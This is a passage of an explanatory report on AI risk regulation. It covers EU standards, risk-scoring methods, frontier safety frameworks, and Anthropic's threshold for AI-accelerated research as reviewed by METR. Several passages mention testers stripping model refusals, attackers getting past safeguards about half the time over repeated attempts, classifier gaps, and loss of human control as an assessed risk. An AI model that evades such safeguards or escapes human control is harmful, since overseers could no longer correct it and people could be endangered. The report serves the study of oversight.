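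Purchasing rules can be stricter, because the buyer can refuse to buy. To sell a cloud service, including a cloud-based AI product, to US federal agencies, a company generally needs an authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP, which applies security controls written by NIST. The controls are voluntary for most of the private sector, but a company that wants federal customers has to meet them and let assessors examine the evidence. They deal with the security of the service, so a chatbot can meet them and still give biased or dangerous answers. A private customer can similarly ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a contract, which may explain why some AI companies have obtained one without any law requiring it.

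### The gap for the most capable models

The Commission's request to the standards bodies covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for these models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament. Companies that develop the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports, but no harmonised standard explains how. The voluntary code of practice offers guidance, but following it does not give companies a presumption of conformity.

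The Commission also cannot fill this gap with common specifications yet, because Article 41 allows them only after a request for standards has failed. The 2026 amendment narrowed another route by removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU. Under the new text, the Commission instead assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

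Harmonised standards do not cover advanced AI models themselves for now, but standards can still affect those models through the products that companies build on them. If the applicant-screening software uses another company's general-purpose model, its provider still needs evidence about accuracy, data and human oversight, and some of that evidence can only come from the model's developer. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of many free and open-source components are exempt from this duty, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. A demanding standard for hiring software could therefore force a model developer to run tests it would otherwise have skipped.

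This influence depends on a customer with enough bargaining power to insist, and a small software firm may have to accept whatever a large developer offers. Because the tests would concern hiring, they would reveal little about whether the same model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A model that a developer uses only inside its own company has no such customer.

Ideas from management standards have also reached developers directly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's provisions on responsibility within a company. A developer that follows the code must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give the people who do them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The publication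 compares these measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the first into a detailed checklist. Much of this is similar to what ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. Developers have considerable freedom in what they write, but outsiders can compare it with the standards.

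The most serious gap is that companies have no agreed way to test whether a model has a dangerous capability, and no threshold at which the developer must stop. They already have standards for assigning responsibility and keeping records, which apply to developers of advanced models much as they apply to makers of hiring software. But a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still release a model that an independent expert would consider too dangerous.

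A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would fill part of this gap, but it would also protect developers, because the Commission would have to overcome a presumption of conformity before acting against a company that had followed it. That would be a fair exchange for clearer duties if the standard's tests were good. If the tests were weak, developers would gain legal protection for doing little more than they already do, and the AI Office might be better off with the code of practice.

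## Risk assessment for AI put to a particular use

Engineers, insurers and regulators developed risk assessment methods for machinery, chemicals and finance. These methods work better for some of AI's harms than for others.

### The common procedure

A typical assessment has six steps. The assessor first writes down what the system is for, who will use it and whom it will affect. The assessor then lists the hazards, which for hiring software might include rejecting qualified people, ranking women below equally qualified men and leaking CVs. The next three steps are to estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, choose safeguards, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Finally, someone has to review the assessment after release, because both the software and the applicants will change.

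The voluntary NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Article 9 of the AI Act, which will bind providers of high-risk systems, both follow this outline:

| Step | NIST framework | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the context | Map | Consider the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse |
| Identify hazards | Map | List known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | Measure | Evaluate those risks and test the system |
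| Choose safeguards | Manage | Change the design first, then add controls, then inform and train deployers |
| Judge the residual risk | Manage | Judge it acceptable for each hazard and overall |
| Review | Manage | Repeat throughout the system's life, using data from after the sale |

NIST's fourth function, govern, applies to every step. It covers who is responsible, which policies they follow and how much risk the organisation will tolerate.

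Neither text gives a number for acceptable risk. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the law professor Kaminski (2023) notes that NIST does not see setting such thresholds as its role. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, but leaves the choice of threshold to them. Kaminski, writing about an earlier draft, doubted that anyone could apply this clause to harms such as loss of dignity.

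A European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, may make Article 9 more specific. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished a text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to public comment. The text covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and explicitly addresses the needs of vulnerable people.

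### What a 3% error rate means

The simplest way to estimate a risk is to multiply three numbers:

expected harm = probability × number of people affected × severity

Suppose a company's software screens 10,000 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 3% of them, or 300 people. If recruiters review the rejections and catch 60% of the mistakes, 120 people are still wrongly rejected. Multiplying the number of wrongful rejections by their average severity gives the expected harm. If a wrongful rejection costs someone €2,000 in lost earnings on average, the review reduces the expected harm from €600,000 to €240,000 a year.

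The formula is useful for comparing safeguards. If better training data cut the error rate to 2%, 200 people would lose out without any review. That is more than with review alone, so a company that can afford only one of the two measures should choose the review. Doing both would reduce the number to 80 if the recruiters still caught 60% of the mistakes.

But the error rate is hard to measure. A rejected applicant never does the job, so the company cannot know whether that person would have done it well. It can ask experienced recruiters to reread a sample of rejected CVs, although they make mistakes too. If the true error rate were between 1% and 6%, between 40 and 240 wrongful rejections would remain after review.

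The 3% also makes the risk to qualified applicants look too small, because it is a share of all applicants and only qualified ones can be wrongly rejected. If 2,000 of the 10,000 are qualified, the software rejects 15% of them, and 6% are still rejected after the review.

The total doesn't show who these people are, either. Suppose that 400 of the qualified applicants have a career gap, perhaps because of illness or childcare. The software wrongly rejects 100 of them, along with 200 of the other 1,600. The recruiters easily recognise a good conventional CV, so they rescue 160 of the 200, but only 20 of the 100. They have caught 60% of the mistakes, as planned. Before the review, applicants with career gaps were twice as likely as the others to be wrongly rejected (25% against 12.5%). Afterwards they are eight times as likely (20% against 2.5%). Both groups' chances have improved, but the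 disparity between them has grown, and an assessor who looked only at the fall from 300 to 120 would miss it. Kaminski considers this typical of risk analysis, which deals with populations and tends to obscure differences between individuals.

Somebody also has to decide whether 120 wrongful rejections are acceptable. Article 9 leaves this decision to the software's provider, and the NIST framework leaves it to whichever organisation has adopted the framework. It is a value judgement, because it weighs an employer's savings against other people's chances of a job, but on paper it can look like a measurement. Kaminski calls this problem the "science charade", a term she takes from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner.

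### Risk matrices

Many assessors have no reliable numbers to multiply, so they often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends dividing each axis into bands, typically three to eight, with labels such as "remote" and "frequent". Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, and the organisation deals with the highest-rated risks first.

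In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed the mathematics of these grids and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks can fall in the same cell. If a likelihood band runs from 1% to 10%, a review that cuts the error rate from 3% to 1.2% and spares 180 applicants a year does not change the rating.

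A risk matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. At one site an ounce of fuel leaks five times an hour, and at the other ten pounds leak once a week. Under a US military standard, the first would probably rate as medium and the second as high, because a single ounce is negligible. Yet the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

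Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more frequent hazards are mild and the rarer ones are severe. For example, a matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divide low from high at 0.5 on each axis. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has an expected harm of 0.065, and it rates as medium because its likelihood is above 0.5. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14, more than twice as much, but it rates as low because both values are below 0.5.

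Some organisations number the bands and multiply the numbers, which makes the result look more precise than it is, because the numbers only give an order, like places in a race. Krisper lists several ways to number the same five bands, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Take one hazard with a very high likelihood and a very low impact, and another with a low likelihood and a medium impact. Their scores are 5 and 6 under the first numbering, so the second hazard ranks as worse, but 16 and 8 under the other, which reverses the ranking.

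Krisper thinks assessors should give up matrices and instead estimate realistic ranges for each quantity and simulate the results. Cox advises only using matrices with caution and explaining the judgments built into them. Julian Talbot (2018), who works in risk management, accepts that matrices can mislead but values them for starting discussion and focusing attention. Those benefits are a reasonable argument for using a matrix to plan a meeting, but a much weaker one for letting it determine whether software is safe enough to sell.

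### A published scoring formula

A composite score combines several factors into one number. In the formula of Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, the assessor rates likelihood (*L*) and impact (*I*) on scales up to 5, multiplies them, and converts the product to a value between 0 and 1:

U = 1 − e^(−kLI)

The constant *k* sets how steeply the curve rises, and the published results imply a value of about 0.12. The assessor then adds five more factors, each also between 0 and 1. With the default weights, the formula is:

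score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

*C* stands for the social sensitivity of the use, *G* for the level of regulation and oversight, *T* for technical exposure, *E* for exposure from where and how the AI is used, and *R* for residual risk.

The weights and default values are public, so anyone can check what the formula does. For recruitment software, the five added factors total 0.53 before the assessor considers likelihood or impact. The worst possible ratings for likelihood and impact add only 0.33, so every hazard scores between 0.53 and 0.86. Muhammad and colleagues' own scorecard, for a general-purpose assistant, has the same problem. Its scores for 29 types of failure range from 0.438 to 0.770, and two types score 0.438 with a likelihood of zero.

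Muhammad and colleagues intended the curve to amplify the most serious risks, but it shrinks the differences between them. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

The likelihood rating is based on how often each type of failure appears in a public database of AI incidents. The database will not include wrongful rejections that nobody notices, and a company's review of its own rejections won't change the count. The review would mainly lower *R*. Even if *R* fell from its default of 0.75 to 0.40 and 60% fewer applicants were wrongly rejected, the worst hazard's score would drop only from 0.86 to 0.81. *G* can even raise the score of a better-managed company, because its suggested values are higher for companies with externally audited AI management than for companies that merely document their procedures.

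Muhammad and colleagues also run the formula 10,000 times with slightly different inputs. This shows an assessor how much the score depends on small errors in the ratings, but not whether the weights make sense.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires some deployers to carry out a separate assessment for fundamental rights. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do this before they use most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses. So must organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that uses hiring software to recruit clerks is covered, but a private employer that uses the same software is generally exempt. This difference is hard to justify from an applicant's point of view, since a wrongful rejection does the same harm in both cases.

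The deployer has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will affect and what harm they could suffer. It also has to explain how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* sets out the plan for a draft questionnaire published on 16 November 2026. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the public can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also asked deployers to try the draft on their own systems. From 2 December 2027, deployers will have to complete the final version before they start using a system and update it if their answers change. They send the results to the market surveillance authority but do not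 have to wait for its approval. The Act as passed in 2024 also requires public bodies to enter a summary in the EU database.

A questionnaire still leaves the deployer to decide how serious each effect is. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) proposes a method for researchers who apply for EU funding, though it is not official guidance. Mantelero had earlier worked on a model template for the Act itself (*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, 2024). The 2026 method gives each right its own rating, from low to very high (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Assessors choose the rating by weighing the probability and severity of the harm, the size of the group at risk and how hard the harm would be to put right. They do not use numeric scores or average the ratings.

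Separate ratings avoid one of the main problems with composite scores. If the council's software hardly affects privacy but probably discriminates against disabled applicants, the average would be moderate, whereas separate ratings would show the discrimination. Cox's objection to subjective ratings still applies, because two assessors can disagree about what counts as "high". Mantelero also warns against relying on the data protection assessments that many organisations already do, because in practice assessors give little attention to other rights.

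Consumer advocates think the legal duty itself is too weak. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation in the assessments and more transparency. American environmental law offers a precedent, which Kaminski describes as risk regulation used for democratic oversight. It requires an environmental impact statement to be published before certain projects can start, so that people can argue about the project while it can still change. Article 27 requires no comparable public debate before a council starts using its software.

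### Whether to use the software at all

Kaminski's broader criticism is that risk regulation usually starts from the assumption that people will use a technology, and then tries to fix its faults. She calls this "techno-correctionist", a term she takes from Jessica Eaglin. In the hiring example, all the effort goes into getting the number below 120, and an assessor could complete every step without asking whether software should sort job applicants at all. Kaminski adds that risk regulation seldom compensates the people it fails to protect. Lowering the software's error rate later would not help applicants it had already wrongly rejected.

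One reply is that risk regulation can start from a ban. In the United States, nobody may sell a new medicine or run a nuclear reactor until a regulator has found it safe enough. Kaminski acknowledges this, so her criticism is about the lighter version that governments have chosen for AI. The AI Act also bans some practices outright, but the list is short. Under the NIST framework, organisations are expected to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead once they have mapped the risks, but this leaves the decision to the organisation that wants the system.

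A stronger reply is that recruiters also reject good applicants when they work without the software. If they would wrongly reject 500 people on their own, then refusing to use the software would lead to 380 more wrongful rejections than using it with human review. This argument only works if somebody has measured how recruiters perform alone, and Article 9 does not require providers to compare their product with that baseline. Adding this requirement would be worthwhile, because providers would have to test the assumption that using their product is better than not using it.

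Kaminski suggests that, alongside risk regulation, lawmakers consider tools they have neglected for AI, including conditional licences, liability and rules on how companies design their systems.

### A document or a permission

In a related criticism, Saparning (2026) argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that the NIST framework, the AI Act, ISO standards and audits all produce documents, but none of them settles whether a particular system may operate in a particular place. He wants AI to have an equivalent of the certificate of airworthiness that aircraft need before they carry passengers.

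Saparning's scheme would score a system from 0 to 100 on each of five qualities: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A jurisdiction would set a minimum for each score, and a system that missed any of them could not operate. Good record-keeping therefore could not make up for a broken shutdown mechanism, as it could under a weighted average. But the published rule mistakenly makes it easier for more dangerous systems to pass, because it defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm. The score for effects on third parties has the same problem, and both scales would need reversing.

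The criticism is not entirely fair to the AI Act, which forbids providers from selling a high-risk system before it has passed a conformity assessment. But Saparning is right about hiring software, which no outsider has to approve because providers assess it themselves.

His remedy would be expensive because it requires a decision for each setting, so hiring software with 500 customers could need 500 authorisations. Somebody would still have to decide how many wrongful rejections are too many, but under his remedy a public authority would make that choice openly, and voters and courts could hold it to account.

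### Whether assessments change decisions

An unfavourable test result can stop a project, at least when the organisation is willing to look for problems. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after its engineers found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amsterdam gave up an algorithm for checking welfare applications after a pilot showed that it was still biased despite years of work to make it fair. These two cases do not show how often such results stop projects, or whether a legal duty to assess makes that more likely.

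New York City's experience is less encouraging. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The law does not require employers to stop using a tool that does badly. When researchers led from Cornell University checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a missing report breaks the law.

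The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several countries for a report published in late 2025. The agency's director, Sirpa Rautio, said at the time that assessing risks to rights is "good for business" (FRA). If so, companies should be willing to do it without much pressure, but interviews cannot establish what companies would have decided without an assessment.

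Notifications under Article 27 will eventually give authorities a large set of comparable assessments. Most will probably concern systems that deployers decided to use, since an organisation that drops a system at the assessment stage has little reason to report it. To find out whether the duty changes decisions, researchers would also need to know which systems organisations rejected.

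## How developers assess their most advanced models

Multiplying probability by harm works reasonably well for hiring software, because wrongful rejections happen every year and a company can count a sample of them. A developer that wants to know whether its newest model could help someone start an epidemic has no comparable cases to count. Suppose the worst case would kill a million people. If its probability is 1 in 100, the expected harm is 10,000 deaths, but if it is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 100. Two experts could give estimates this far apart, and choosing one over the other would change the result a hundredfold, much more than a safeguard that halved the risk.

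Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends mostly on how much the assessor trusts the pessimist. With equal weight on both estimates, the expected harm is 5,050 deaths, 99% of it from the pessimist's estimate. If the assessor gives the pessimist a weight of 10%, the expected harm falls to 1,090 deaths.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. When an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its probability per trial is below about 3/*n*. Thirty model releases without a catastrophe would show only that the probability is below about 10% per release, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such releases. Even these estimates are optimistic, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) write in *Frontier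 AI Safety and Governance* that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not well enough understood. They recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance.

### From a probability to a threshold

Frontier safety frameworks use capability thresholds. The developer checks whether the model can do something that a catastrophe would require, rather than estimating how likely the catastrophe is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier.

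To assess the risk from biological weapons, for example, a developer starts with a threat, such as a person with some laboratory training who wants to make a known pathogen but gets stuck on steps that published papers leave out. It then sets a threshold, which might be that the model gives this person substantially more help than a search engine could.

Testers need a measurable definition of "substantially". They usually begin with cheap tests, such as questions about laboratory work that experts can answer and novices can't. An uplift trial, which costs more, compares plans for the work made by one group using the model and another using only the internet. If experts find 50% of the critical steps in the first group's plans and 20% in the second's, the model has improved performance by a factor of 2.5. The developer should have decided beforehand whether 2.5 crosses the threshold.

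Testers also have to find out what the model can do at its best. The model may refuse dangerous questions or lack a tool that a determined user would add, so testers try to remove the refusals, supply tools and repeat the tasks many times. They could still miss some of its abilities, so developers often set a warning level below the threshold.

These tests are most convincing when a model does badly. A model that can't answer the easy questions probably wouldn't help an attacker, but one that answers them all may or may not. According to Bengio and colleagues, after testing new models in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could not rule out that their models might help someone create a biological weapon, and all three added protections as a precaution. This is good evidence that frameworks can change what a company does before anyone has proved that a model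 is dangerous.

The protections include training the model to refuse, checking who its users are, guarding the weights against theft, and running separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers. None of them is reliable alone. In 2025, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a safeguard can look strong in a single test and still fail against a persistent attacker. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

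The last step is to decide whether the residual risk is low enough to release the model. This requires a judgment about probability, which the threshold seemed to avoid. An executive who approves a model with dangerous capabilities and good safeguards is assuming that the safeguards will rarely fail, whether or not anyone writes down a probability.

### Who decides, and what stops a model

The frameworks of the three companies differ more in what holds up a model than in who makes the decision.

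| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | Google's internal governance bodies, which review a safety case |
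| What holds up a model | No fixed trigger for pausing alone | A "High" capability delays release until safeguards are sufficient; a "Critical" one halts development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | A model that reaches a "critical capability level" waits until a governance body accepts the safety case |
| How the rules change | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose directors | The company may revise them, and may relax them if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Google may revise them, and its adoption of the measures may depend on what other developers do |

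Everyone in the first row works for the company or sits on its board, so a release needs no outside approval. Some are more independent than others from the staff who built the model, but all have some interest in the company's success.

OpenAI's halt at the "Critical" level is the clearest stopping rule of the three, although OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level and which safeguards are adequate. Its clause about rivals lets it relax a requirement only if it confirms that the risks have changed, publicly announces the adjustment, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

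Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The version it adopted that month replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic was leading the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. The new version also separated the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

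The argument for this change is that a pause by one careful company might only let less careful ones take the lead. That could well be true, particularly if several companies are close together. But if each developer holds back only if the others do, none has to go first, and each judges for itself whether its rivals have done enough. The commitments then give outsiders little idea of what would make a company stop.

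### The EU's code of practice

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, uses the same basic procedure and adds an obligation to explain it to a regulator. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

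Signatories have to assess four named risks for every such model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with serious cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Companies must also look for other systemic risks that the model might pose. For each risk, the company writes acceptance criteria, which state how much risk it will tolerate and why. The criteria must include measurable tiers, normally defined by what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. In the biological example, a model might reach a lower tier if it can explain published methods, and a higher one if it can guide a novice through the steps that the publications leave out.

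The company compares its test results with the tiers and allows a margin for error. It may go ahead only if it finds every systemic risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model, delay it or take it off the market. Before the model goes on sale, the company sends the AI Office a report that sets out the results and justifies the decision. It must normally bring in independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

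The acceptance criteria are probably the code's most useful addition, because they make it harder for a company to decide after a bad result that it was acceptable. But the code sets no maximum level of risk. A company could comply by setting a lenient tier and explaining it clearly, unless the AI Office was confident enough to challenge the explanation.

The code also requires companies to assign four responsibilities for this work. A board committee oversees the risks, and managers such as the head of research or the head of product own them. A chief risk officer or similar executive supports and monitors those managers and should not also run the business that creates the risk. Internal auditors or outside firms provide assurance. Banks divide responsibility in much the same way, so that the person who wants to make a loan is not the only one who checks it.

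The European Commission's October 2026 report on these provisions concentrates on this allocation as the area most in need of clarification. Companies must describe the allocation in their frameworks, which gives the AI Office something specific to check. They must also promote a healthy risk culture, so that the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. This is much harder to check, because an organisation chart can show that a company has a chief risk officer, but not whether anyone listens when the officer objects to a launch.

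### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, makes parts of the voluntary frameworks binding. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

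The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its assessment of these risks and of any role outside evaluators played. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

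Senate Bill 53 also covers models that the public never sees. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is an advantage over laws that apply only once a product is launched, but the state relies on the companies' own assessments and does not approve the models.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety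 incidents, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

Both states require a large developer to have a framework but let the company set the thresholds. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the best-documented example of what happens when a company reaches a threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

If AI models do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities could advance faster than people can test them or understand how they came about. Anthropic's policy therefore has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years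 at the baseline pace. A doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely. The threshold is also met if Anthropic expects such a doubling but has not yet observed it.

A doubling in progress is a much bigger change than a doubling in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

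speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra also allows for good ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and estimates roughly ten times, though she calls this very uncertain.

Advanced models are difficult to assess. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI, concluded that the report did not adequately support its findings on automated research. METR criticised the survey's sample size and question wording, and objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

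In its next report, published in August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Models did so well on them that the scores no longer showed how capable the models were. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found these capabilities getting harder to measure in publicly available models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the August report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to its products, and that research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

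### What METR found

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic let METR examine the underlying evidence. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. It controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact non-public information. METR is not entirely independent of the industry. It acknowledges that AI companies, including Anthropic, have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure and bill for use.

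METR published the results on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the evidence for this judgment. The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

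| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The range is wide, and METR considered most of the alternative assumptions roughly as consistent with the data as its own. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later increase look bigger. However, the scores of unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate that excluded the newest internal models was about 1.7. Someone with access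 only to public models would therefore have had a weaker case for acceleration.

Staff reported a larger effect. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are often bad at judging their own productivity, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run.

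METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it, and tentatively put AI's share in October 2026 at about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of that increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied progress by about 1.7. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its past pace without reaching double the pace it would have had without AI. The policy refers to both baselines, so reasonable people could disagree about when the company crossed the threshold.

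### The August report and the redactions

A companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared the public August report with the private version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found that the public version understated the acceleration.

The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

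"Less than two" accurately describes 1.97, but a reader would hardly guess from it how close Anthropic was to its own warning level. The wording is partly defensible because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it could have told readers that too.

In its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR could describe where the important redactions were, but not what they contained. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

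In October, METR had published a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. In November, deeper access gave METR better evidence, but also more material that Anthropic did not want to publish.

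Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. The second concern is also about safety, since publishing how to speed up AI research could increase the danger that the threshold is meant to identify. But it only justifies keeping the details from competitors and the public. Anthropic could still show them to a government body bound to confidentiality. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena the company.

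### What changed after Anthropic met the threshold

Anthropic announced in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It confirmed that it had met the threshold in a second amendment on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment.

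The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in the system card (a document on the model's capabilities and risks) that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card finding covers only that model, while the decision concerns where the company's research is heading. Acting on expectations is sensible when benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration the company expects from them.

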